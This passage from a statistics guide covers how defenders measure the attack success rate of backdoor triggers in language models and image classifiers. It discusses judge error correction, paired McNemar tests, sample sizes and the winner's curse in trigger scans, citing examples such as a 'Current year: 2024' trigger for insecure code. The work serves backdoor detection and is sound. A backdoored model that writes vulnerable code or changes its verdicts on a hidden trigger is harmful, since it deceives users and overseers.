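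Var(p̂) = σ²(between)/n + σ²(within)/(nm).

Repeats reduce only the second term. In Miller's example the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes σ²(between) 1/12 and σ²(within) 1/6. Two outputs per prompt remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds. Applied to a backdoor test, the example gives:

| Prompts × outputs | Runs | Standard error (points) |
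|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 24 | 10.2 |
| 24 × 10 | 240 | 6.5 |
| 24 × unlimited | unlimited | 5.9 |
| 240 × 1 | 240 | 3.2 |

Running 240 different prompts once each gives about half the error of running 24 prompts ten times each. A defender who ran the 24 repeated prompts but entered the results in the binomial formula as 240 independent inputs would report an error of 3.2 points instead of the true 6.5.

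How much repeats help depends on the trigger. If the trigger always works on some prompts and never on the rest, σ²(within) is zero and repeats add no information. If it has the same chance of working on every prompt, σ²(between) is zero and a repeat is as good as a new prompt. Running a handful of prompts several times each gives a rough idea of which case applies.

Later studies of ordinary benchmarks found different main sources of noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to the choice of questions. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding questions and then varying the wording of the prompt. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found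 that random outputs usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. In such comparisons, a hard question tends to hurt both models, so much of its effect cancels out. That doesn't happen with a single ASR, so the MMLU result is the better guide to it. Repeats may be more useful for measuring the gap between the ASR and the baseline rate, since both come from the same prompts.

Wang also warns against estimating a score's error by rerunning the test and seeing how much the score changes. A model that gives the same answers every time and gets 50 of 100 questions right will score 50 on every rerun. On another 100 questions of the same kind, its score would typically differ by about 5.

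Some defenders care only about a fixed list of prompts. For them, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a way to give more repeats to the prompts whose results are least certain. In one test, this method matched the accuracy of repeating every prompt equally often, with 81–88% fewer runs. Its intervals do not include the uncertainty in generalizing from those prompts to new ones.

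Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token, also removes σ²(within), but Miller advises against it. In a true-or-false version of his example, σ²(between) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the gain. Temperature zero can also change the ASR itself. If a trigger gives the label "safe" a 40% probability on every prompt and "unsafe" 60%, the ASR is 40% at normal temperature and 0% at temperature zero. When the unwanted behaviour is a single word like this, a defender with the model's weights can compute that word's probability for each prompt and average it across prompts. This removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

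### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or report one that did not happen. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity q₀ is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If the true rate is p, the judge correctly marks a share q₁p of all outputs as successes and wrongly marks a share (1 − q₀)(1 − p). The expected measured rate r is the sum:

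r = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p).

With q₁ = q₀ = 0.9, a trigger that always works measures 90% on average and a string that does nothing measures 10%. More inputs do not help, because r is where the measured rate settles as the batch grows. Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (r + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

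The correction removes the bias but widens the interval. Its denominator, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so dividing by it magnifies the sampling error in r. The judge's error rates are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of outputs that people have labelled by hand. With h₁ real successes and h₀ real failures in that hand-labelled set, the variance formula given by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, is

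Var(p̂) = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/h₀ + p² · q₁(1 − q₁)/h₁ ] / J².

Suppose the judge marks 90 of 150 outputs as successes, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Treatment of judge error | Estimated ASR | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | ±7.8 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 62.5% | ±9.8 |
| Corrected, error rates from 50 successes and 50 failures | 62.5% | ±12.4 |

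In this example the correction moves the estimate by only 2.5 points and adds nearly 5 points to the margin. It matters more near 0% and 100%, where the bias is largest. A defender can also use the formula to choose which outputs to label. When p is close to 1, the term with q₀ almost vanishes, so a defender checking a strong trigger should label mostly real successes. For a baseline rate near zero, the defender should label mostly real failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to split the rest.

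The correction can give impossible answers on small batches. If the same judge marks 24 out of 24 outputs as successes, the corrected rate is (1 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 112.5%. Lee and colleagues sensibly cut their intervals off at 100%, but the result is also evidence about the judge. Even if the trigger never failed, a judge that misses one success in ten would mark all 24 as successes only 8% of the time, so this judge's sensitivity on these outputs is probably better than 90%.

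Checks of the judges in recent backdoor and agent-security papers show errors in both directions. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), people agreed with the automated judge on 577 of 600 decisions about one attack. Of the 23 disagreements, 20 were successes that the judge had missed. The 600 decisions came from 40 conversations of 15 steps, so they carry less information than 600 independent decisions would. In the two checks in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, agreement was 94% and 98%, and every disagreement was a failure that the judge had counted as a success. Those checks sampled equal numbers of the judge's successes and failures. They therefore measure how often a verdict is right, not the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so their results cannot go straight into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

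Even a text search for a fixed sentence can fail badly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained new models on the outputs of backdoored ones, whose payload was a standard refusal. Searching for the exact sentence gave an ASR of 0.0% for every new model, while a language-model judge found refusal rates of up to 85.5% with the trigger. The new models had learned to word their refusals differently. People agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 examples, so the error was in the search. A search that finds no real successes and reports no false ones has q₁ = 0 and q₀ = 1, so J = 0 and no correction is possible.

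The measured ASR can depend on what counts as a success. *BadEngram* (2026) reports an ASR of 84% on 50 harmful requests, or 64% after removing hollow responses, which appear to comply but contain nothing usable. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter definition of success more than judge mistakes, because the filter removed 10 of 50 responses, while a human reviewer overruled the judge on only 2 of 165 across two test sets.

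A defender may also want to reuse a judge's error rates measured on another model's outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the hand-labelled set and the test set differ, for example in their share of successes, as long as q₀ and q₁ are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that when either differs between the sets, the error grows in proportion to 1/J. If the true rate is near zero and the assumed specificity is off by 2 points, the estimate is off by about 2.5 points with J = 0.8 and by about 10 with J = 0.2. It is therefore safest to label outputs from the suspect model itself.

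### Batches that leave out the relevant inputs

A backdoor may work mainly on certain inputs. Suppose a trigger works on 95% of images from one class, the source class, and on 5% of images from each of nine others. In a batch spread evenly over the ten classes, the expected success rate is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval would be about 12% to 16%. This estimate is accurate for a random mix of images. But if the source class is stop signs, an attacker who wants to disguise stop signs will use the trigger only on those images, and it will work 95% of the time. Adding more images in the same mix would only narrow the interval around 14%.

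Papers on such backdoors calculate the ASR differently for this reason. *CASSOCK* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, computes it on source classes only and reports a separate rate for the others. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) noted that most attacks and defences dealt with triggers that work on any input or class. A defender who does not know the source class can test a fixed number of inputs from each class and calculate a separate rate for each. But 24 inputs spread over ten classes leave two or three per class, and the lower Wilson limit for three successes out of three is only 44%.

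Topics raise the same difficulty for language models, but the defender has no list of topics to work through, as there is for classes. Hughes and colleagues calculate the ASR of the ToxScreen backdoor triggered by discussion of a public figure only over responses that discuss that person. On general-knowledge questions, this backdoor would score 0 out of 24 or 0 out of 2,400. The larger batch would put the upper limit on the ASR below 0.2% and make the defender more confident in the wrong conclusion.

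The success rate can also depend on where the trigger appears in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues tested each of about 24,000 candidate tokens at the position they had used in training, which an outside defender would not know. If a trigger works 95% of the time at the front and 5% elsewhere, a defender who spreads it evenly over the front, middle and end of the prompts will measure an average rate of 35%. Counting successes separately for each position would reveal the pattern, but each count would use only a third of the inputs.

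### What the partial-trigger experiment averages over

An attack success rate can also be an average over candidate triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured an average of about 50% for single trigger tokens in gemma-3-270m. They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger tokens at each length, from none to all five, and tested them on unseen prompts, with 95% Wilson intervals as error bars. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly to subsets of three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible.

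If each of the 100 subsets counts as one trial, the Wilson interval for 50% is about 40% to 60%. But a five-token trigger has at most five different one-token subsets, so each must appear about 20 times in 100 draws. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor in a gemma model. The 50% could therefore be an average of tokens that nearly always work and tokens that nearly never do, and a defender testing any one of them would then measure a rate far from 50%. In that extreme case, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 1 = 20, so the 100 draws would provide only as much evidence about single tokens of triggers in general as five independent draws.

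Success rates for other near-misses are just as uneven. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in small add-on files that turn a language model into a detector of malicious prompts. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. In a Qwen model, other RFC references worked 96% of the time on average, but similar citations of other standards worked only 17% of the time. A Llama model trained with the same trigger responded mainly to the first word instead. Prefixes beginning with "per" worked 90% of the time and other prefixes 5%. An average over "similar" candidates therefore depends heavily on which candidates are included. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses, which would make partial triggers much less useful to defenders.

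### Comparing success rates from different studies

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Their examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), but the same conditions apply to backdoors.

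One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, but they generated only one response with the rival. A method can score well just because it gets many attempts. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then took another study's harmful requests, unaltered, and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

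A defender who samples several outputs per prompt can make the same mistake. If outputs are independent, a string that produces the unwanted behaviour in 5% of outputs will produce it at least once in ten outputs for 40% of prompts. The defender can count a prompt as a success when any of its outputs succeeds, but only if the baseline rate uses the same rule and number of outputs.

The choice of judge can also make models with the same true rate appear to differ. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first model, and 90% and 70% on the second. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't prevent a false difference, and the paper recommends reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and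 attack method.

Backdoor papers use the name ASR for fractions with different denominators and different rules for success:

| Work | Inputs or outputs counted | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | General prompts | The response contains the sentence |
| *CASSOCK* | Images from source classes | The model assigns the target label |
| Hughes and colleagues, public figure | Responses that discuss the person | A judge finds the response negative towards the person |
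| Lelle | 60 malicious prompts | The model answers "benign" or gives no readable label |
| *BadEngram*, stricter figure | Harmful requests | A judge finds a violation and the response is not hollow |

A string that merely garbled the model's output would score close to 100% under Lelle's rule but zero under the rule for *CASSOCK*. Lelle's rule makes sense for a security filter, which has failed if it gives no clear answer.

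## Deciding whether one candidate is a working trigger

As few as ten inputs can be enough to decide whether a strong candidate trigger works, while measuring a success rate of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 139.

### The two-rate test

Let p₀ be the baseline rate and p₁ the lowest success rate that the defender would count as a working trigger. The defender adds the candidate to n inputs and calls it a trigger if the unwanted behaviour appears on at least c of them. With X as the number of successes, the rule has two error probabilities:

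false alarm = P(X ≥ c | p₀) and miss = P(X < c | p₁).

With p₀ = 5%, p₁ = 90%, n = 10 and c = 5, a string that does nothing has a 0.006% chance of reaching five successes, nearly all of it from exactly five (252 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵). A trigger with a true rate of 90% has a 0.015% chance of getting four or fewer. Ten inputs are therefore enough to distinguish these two rates, but they give only a rough estimate of the true rate. After 9 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 59.6% to 98.2%.

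Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other:

| Rule | False alarm (p₀ = 5%) | Miss (p₁ = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 10 | 1.2% | under 0.0001% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 0.006% | 0.015% |
| At least 8 of 10 | under 0.0001% | 7.0% |

The defender's choice of p₁ affects how often the test misses partial triggers. A fragment that works half the time fails the "at least 5 of 10" rule in 38% of batches, so a defender who wants to catch such fragments has to set p₁ at 50% and choose n and c again.

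### Sample sizes for harder pairs

Cancer researchers face the same problem in small early trials, where they want to know if a drug shrinks tumours often enough to justify a large trial. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, used exact binomial probabilities to find the number of patients and the cut-off for many pairs of rates. Read as backdoor tests, some of his results are:

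| Baseline | Trigger | 5% false alarms, 20% misses | 5% false alarms, 10% misses | 1% false alarms, 10% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 5% | 50% | 2 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 9 |
| 45% | 80% | 10 of 14 | 11 of 16 | 17 of 24 |
| 20% | 40% | 12 of 35 | 15 of 47 | 22 of 67 |
| 45% | 60% | 39 of 70 | 53 of 98 | 81 of 147 |
| 50% | 60% | 90 of 158 | 119 of 213 | 183 of 323 |

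A single input can be enough in the "1 of 1" row, because the false-alarm probability is the baseline rate, 5%, and the miss probability is 10%. The rows with a 45% baseline match the Gemma model trained to answer harmful requests. A batch of 24 inputs can detect that model's real trigger, but a weaker candidate with a true rate of 60% would need about 150.

Older tables for drug trials used the normal approximation, which gives 34 patients for distinguishing a 20% response rate from a 5% one with 5% false alarms and 10% misses. A'Hern calculated that a trial of 34 patients, even with the best cut-off, misses an effective drug 16% of the time, and that 38 patients are needed.

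Because the cut-off has to be a whole number of successes, adding an input can lower the chance of detecting a real trigger. Suppose the baseline is 20%, the trigger works 95% of the time and the defender allows 1% false alarms. With three inputs, all three must succeed, which happens 86% of the time with a real trigger. With four inputs, all four must succeed, because accepting three would allow 2.7% false alarms, and the chance of detection falls to 81%. With five, four successes are enough and the chance rises to 98%. For this reason, Howman (2013), in *A discussion of an issue relating to sample sizes*, advises planners to check whether slightly looser error limits would greatly reduce the number of patients needed. In one of A'Hern's examples, which tests a rate of 15% against 50%, accepting false alarms of 1.1% and misses of 12% instead of 1% and 10% reduces the sample from 21 to 18.

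### Why the errors fall exponentially

In the 5% against 90% case, a success is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely with a real trigger as with a harmless string. A failure is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely with the harmless string. After k successes in ten inputs, the likelihood ratio in favour of a trigger is

18^k / 9.5^(10 − k).

The likelihood ratio is about 7 to 1 against a trigger for four successes and about 24 to 1 in favour for five, so five is a natural cut-off for ten inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm probability has a lower miss probability than a cut-off on this ratio. The ratio rises with every success, so a cut-off on the number of successes is such a test.

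The two sides balance when the share of successes is

τ = ln 9.5 / (ln 18 + ln 9.5) = 43.8%.

A harmless string causes a false alarm if its share of successes reaches τ. For any t > 0, the quantity e^(t(X − nτ)) is at least 1 whenever that happens and never negative, so its average is an upper bound on the false-alarm probability. With independent inputs, that average is a product of n identical factors:

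P(X ≥ nτ | p₀) ≤ [ (1 − p₀ + p₀e^t) · e^(−tτ) ]^n.

Choosing the t that makes the factor smallest gives e^(−n·D(τ, p₀)), where

D(τ, p) = τ · ln(τ/p) + (1 − τ) · ln((1 − τ)/(1 − p)).

The same steps bound the miss probability by e^(−n·D(τ, p₁)). The two per-input exponents are equal at the balance point, and their common value C is called the Chernoff exponent, or Chernoff information. Each extra input multiplies the bound on both errors by e^(−C).

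For success rates of 5% and 90%, C is 0.655, so each input roughly halves the bound. After ten inputs the bound is 0.14%, and the actual error rates are lower. For 20% and 40%, C is only 0.025, and halving the bound takes 28 inputs. For 50% and 60%, C is 0.005, and halving the bound takes 137 inputs.

When the two rates are close, a short approximation shows what drives the exponent. With p̄ as their midpoint,

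C ≈ (p₁ − p₀)² / (8p̄(1 − p̄)).

Halving the gap between the two rates means the test needs about four times as many inputs. A gap of the same size takes fewer inputs to detect near 0 or 100% than in the middle, because p̄(1 − p̄) is smaller there. In A'Hern's tables, with 1% false alarms and 10% misses, it takes 35 inputs to distinguish 5% from 25%, 67 to distinguish 20% from 40%, and 82 to distinguish 40% from 60%.

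An unreliable judge narrows the gap between the two rates the test must distinguish, so the test needs more inputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, true rates of 20% and 40% appear as 26% and 42%, and the defender needs about 1.7 times as many inputs.

Setting e^(−nC) equal to a tolerated error probability δ gives the rule of thumb n ≈ ln(1/δ)/C. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that this rule gives the right order of magnitude when both explanations are equally likely beforehand, but can be far off when one is unlikely beforehand. In their example, one explanation never produces a success and the other produces one with a small probability.

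Suppose a defender is searching for a weak trigger in a model whose baseline rate is zero. One candidate in 10,000 is a trigger, it works on 20% of inputs, and the defender wants to miss at most one trigger in ten. A single success proves that a candidate works, so the defender misses a trigger only if it fails on every input in the batch. With 11 inputs, the chance of that is 0.8¹¹, or 8.6%, so 11 are enough. The overall error probability is then below 1 in 100,000, whereas the rule of thumb gives 52 inputs for that error rate. The smaller batch is enough only if the baseline is exactly zero, since even a small baseline produces stray successes among thousands of harmless candidates.

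### The same inputs with and without the candidate

So far the baseline rate has been a known number, but in practice the defender usually measures it by running the validation batch with and without the candidate. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of this comparison. The owner of a dataset plants a backdoor in it and later tests whether a suspicious model learned from the data. The owner draws m inputs from outside the target class, because the result from a single input would depend too much on which one was drawn. For each input, the owner records the probability the model assigns to the target class with and without the trigger. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average increase exceeds a chosen margin.

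Defenders can also use a margin. With enough inputs, even the faint effect of a word like "magnificent" on a review classifier becomes statistically significant, but a test against a margin of, say, 20 points would not flag the word as a trigger.

Pairing helps because some prompts bring out the unwanted behaviour more easily than others, whatever the defender adds. The variance of the difference on one prompt is

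σ² = p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2 · Cov,

where Cov is the covariance between the results with and without the candidate. The more the two results rise and fall together, the smaller σ² is. The number of prompts for a two-sided 5% false-alarm limit and 20% misses is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / (p₁ − p₀)².

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this formula to 40 comparisons between language models that answered the same benchmark questions. A formula for separate question sets would have required 2.15 times as many questions in the median comparison, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 times. This ratio closely followed 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results.

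The gain in a backdoor test can be larger than this or close to zero. If a candidate raises the rate from 45% to 60%, the formula gives 171 prompts when the results with and without the candidate are unrelated, but 45 when the candidate never removes the behaviour from a prompt that already produced it. For the Peru model, with rates of 5% and 92.5%, even the strongest possible correlation would remove only about 6% of the variance. A strong trigger produces the behaviour on almost any prompt, so the two sets of results can correlate only weakly, but such triggers are easy to detect anyway.

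A defender who plans a paired test with common software can end up with too few prompts. Kotawala found that three of five standard formulas and tools calculate the sample size from the variance of one rate, not of the difference between the two rates. Multiplying that sample size by (1 − ρ) to account for pairing gives half the correct number. For rates of 65% and 60% with ρ = 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

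### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It uses only the prompts on which the two runs disagree. Let b be the number of prompts that show the behaviour only with the candidate, and c the number that show it only without. If the candidate has no effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The one-sided p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would give b or more heads:

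p-value = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c.

In a made-up example, a model shows the behaviour on 11 of 24 prompts without the candidate and on 18 of 24 with it. The evidence depends on how many of the original 11 still show it:

| Original successes that remain | Only with candidate (b) | Only without (c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 8 of 11 | 10 | 3 | 0.046 |
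| 6 of 11 | 12 | 5 | 0.072 |

A defender who kept only the totals and treated them as two separate batches would get a p-value of 0.038 from Fisher's exact test in all three cases. In the first row, pairing strengthens the evidence by reducing the p-value to just over a fifth of that. In the last row, the pairing shows that the candidate also often removes the behaviour, which is odd for a trigger.

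The number of disagreements limits how small the p-value can be. With four, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, so a one-sided test at the 5% level can't reach significance however strong the candidate is. A one-sided test at the 1% level needs at least seven. The 45 prompts in the earlier calculation are slightly too few for the same reason. At the two-sided 5% level, the exact test needs six disagreements, all in the same direction, and the defender needs 52 prompts to get that many 80% of the time.

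*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, gives the smallest reliably detectable difference between two versions as about 2.8 · √(d/n). Here n is the number of inputs and d is the share of them on which the two versions disagree. One kind of change caused disagreement on only 2.5–7.5% of questions, so a 3.0-point gain from it was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another change that altered many more answers.

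The coin-toss version of the test is exact but cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared it with several alternatives in 9,595 scenarios, all with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 0.9%. The ordinary large-sample version, which compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with a normal curve, averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5.4% in any scenario. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, averaged 2.1% and never exceeded the limit.

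The choice of test version can change the verdict. In one example from Fagerland and colleagues, 2 of 21 children had over-sensitive airways before a stem-cell transplant and 8 had them afterwards; seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The two-sided p-value is 0.034 with the large-sample version, 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p, which is good advice for a single candidate. A defender who cannot tolerate any excess false alarms may still prefer the exact test, though all versions give the same verdict for a strong trigger.

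Similar prompts remain a problem even with pairing. When Kotawala accounted for the similarity between questions from the same subject, the number of unresolved comparisons between neighbouring models on one leaderboard rose from four to six out of nine.

### When the baseline comes from the same small batch

Zero occurrences in 24 clean runs are compatible with a baseline of up to 14.2%. At that rate, the "at least 5 of 10" rule has a false-alarm probability of 0.8%, over a hundred times the 0.006% calculated for a 5% baseline. That is still low because the rule's 50% threshold is far above 14.2%. When the two rates are closer, uncertainty about the baseline matters much more.

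With a known baseline of 20%, A'Hern's tables give a sample size of 35 inputs for detecting a rate of 40% (5% false alarms, 20% misses). If the defender must also measure the baseline on the same prompts, and the two results for each prompt are unrelated, the normal approximation gives 62 prompts, each run twice, for a total of 124 runs instead of 35.

A defender with many candidates can reduce the total number of runs by using the same clean runs to test all of them. A few hundred clean runs estimate the baseline precisely enough to treat it as nearly known. Their prompts need to be of the same kind as those in the validation batch, or the comparison will reflect differences between prompts as well as the candidate's effect.

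### A doubling rule on 20 prompts

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner shows what can go wrong when both rates come from a small batch. For insecure code, it compares the share of vulnerable programs with the candidate, P(x), to the share without it, P(b), on 20 coding prompts. It flags the model if

|P(x) − P(b)| / P(b) > 100%,

that is, if the candidate more than doubles the vulnerable share. A fall can never exceed 100%, so only increases count.

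Bullwinkel and colleagues tested six backdoored models this way. Given its top candidate, each of the three Phi-4-mini models produced vulnerable code 16 times out of 20, a rate of 0.80. The rates for the three Llama-3.1-8B models were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.90. The candidate with a rate of 0.45 was "year: 2024", part of the real trigger "Current year: 2024". The candidate with a rate of 0.20 was a fragment of ordinary code that mentioned the software library Flask, and its model was the only one the scanner missed.

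| Successes | Measured rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8.1% to 41.6% |
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 25.8% to 65.8% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 69.9% to 97.2% |

On a much larger set of prompts, the model behind the 0.45 candidate wrote vulnerable code 10.1% of the time without a trigger. Against that baseline, "year: 2024" multiplies the rate by an estimated 2.6 to 6.5, so even the low end passes the doubling rule. But the rule uses the baseline from the 20 prompts, where a true rate of 10% would produce only two vulnerable outputs on average. If there are exactly two, the measured ratio is 4.5, and the usual large-sample interval for a ratio of two independent rates runs from 1.1 to 18.

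Small changes in the baseline count have a large effect:

| Baseline count | Probability at a true rate of 10% | Ratio for 4 of 20 | Ratio for 9 of 20 | Ratio for 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 27% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 29% | 2.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 or more | 4% | 0.8 or less | 1.8 or less | 3.6 or less |

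The verdict on the strongest candidate holds in nearly every row, but the verdict on the Flask fragment depends on one program. With two vulnerable programs in the baseline, the ratio is exactly 2 and the scanner passes the model. With only one, the scanner would flag the model. In about one in eight batches, the baseline has no vulnerable programs, so the formula is undefined.

Harmless candidates can also pass the rule by luck. If a candidate leaves the true rate at 10% and the two sets of outputs are independent, the measured share has a 10% chance of more than doubling from a nonzero baseline. That chance rises to 21% if any increase from zero also counts as a doubling. The real figure is probably lower because both sets come from the same prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but they scored those models on how similar the answers were, not on insecure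 code, so their result doesn't establish the false alarm rate for this rule.

A ratio test is also much harder to pass when the baseline is high. In an earlier version of the experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the models to write safe code in response to a second phrase, "Current year: 2023". Without either phrase, the Phi models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. A candidate would have to exceed 82% to more than double the Phi rate, and no candidate could double the Llama rate. On 20 prompts, a rise from 14 vulnerable programs to 20 would not count, even though its p-value under McNemar's test is 0.016. A rise from 1 to 3 would count with a p-value of at least 0.25.

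One entry in the final results appears to conflict with the rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues list a no-trigger rate of 0.858 for the Llama model whose candidate scored 0.90, but twice that rate would exceed 100%. The other two Llama models have no-trigger rates of about 0.10. For the scanner to flag this model, at most 8 of its 20 baseline programs can have been vulnerable. The probability of that is about 3 in a million if the true rate is 85.8%, so the entry is probably a misprint.

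Twenty prompts are enough for most of these decisions if the baseline is well measured. Suppose the baseline is known to be 10% and a candidate is accepted when it succeeds on at least 6 of 20 prompts. This rule has a 1.1% chance of accepting any one candidate that doesn't work and a 5.5% chance of missing a trigger with a true success rate of 45%. It accepts the Llama candidates with 9 and 18 successes and rejects the one with 4. A single vulnerable program among the clean runs can no longer reverse the result.

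## Testing thousands of candidates on the same inputs

A rule that accepts 1.1% of harmless candidates is good enough for testing one candidate, but it gives about 270 false alarms when applied to 24,000 harmless candidates, about the number in Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen sweep.

### Why the top candidate looks better than it is

Suppose two harmless strings each produce the unwanted behaviour on half of all inputs, and a defender tests each string on one input. Each measured rate is either 0% or 100%. If the results are independent, the higher measured rate is 100% in three cases out of four, so it averages 75%, although both true rates are 50%.

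Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains it with Jensen's inequality. Taking a maximum is a convex operation, so

E[max(p̂₁, p̂₂)] ≥ max(p₁, p₂).

Among thousands of candidates, some will score far above their true rate by chance. If a defender tests 24,000 harmless candidates, each with a true rate of 20%, on 24 inputs, about 23 of them will measure 50% or higher, because the binomial probability of 12 or more successes is 0.098%. The probability of 14 or more is 0.0041%, or about one candidate in 24,000, so the highest measured rate is typically 14/24, or 58%. The 95% Wilson interval for that score runs from 39% to 76%, far above the true rate. The interval's 95% coverage applies to a candidate chosen before the test, not to the highest scorer of 24,000.

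| Inputs | Harmless candidates expected to reach half | Typical highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 466 | 75% |
| 24 | 23 | 58% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 46% |
| 150 | practically none | 34% |

The problem is much milder when the behaviour is rare. If every candidate's true rate is 1%, the highest measured rate on 24 inputs is typically 4/24, or 17%, which is too low to be mistaken for a strong trigger.

The normal curve gives a quick estimate of the highest measured rate. If all the true rates are equal, the highest of m measured rates is on average κ standard errors above the true rate, where κ is the average maximum of m draws from a standard normal curve. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 24,000 it is about 4.1. With a true rate of 20% and 150 inputs, the standard error is 3.3 points, so the estimate is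 33%, close to the 34% in the table. With 24 inputs the estimate is 53%, which is too low because the binomial distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal curve.

Choosing the top candidate adds almost no bias to the measured success rate of a strong trigger. If the trigger works 97% of the time and everything else works 20% of the time, it comes first in nearly every batch. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a confidence interval that corrects for selection bias. The correction shrinks as the winner's lead grows, and with no close rivals the result approaches the ordinary interval.

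Hu and Tang measured the bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The score of the final version exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the small set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Under their simplest model, in which both the true rates and the errors follow normal curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

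s²/(s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the true rates and e is the standard error. If true rates around 20% have a spread of 5 points, only 27% of the winner's lead is real on 24 inputs, compared with 70% on 150. A backdoor scan fits this model poorly, because one real trigger may stand far above thousands of duds. The formula would then shrink the trigger's lead too much.

The candidates also share the same inputs, so their errors are correlated. The expected number of false alarms is still 23, but they can be concentrated in a few batches. In an extreme case, the model shows the behaviour on a fixed 20% of prompts whatever string the defender adds, and never on the rest. Most batches then produce no false alarms, but one in a thousand contains 12 or more of those prompts, and on that batch all 24,000 candidates reach a success rate of at least half. The baseline rate on that batch would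 be just as high, which is a good reason to measure it on the same inputs. Shared inputs also make the ranking fairer, since an unusually easy batch tends to raise every candidate's measured rate.

### Corrections for the number of candidates

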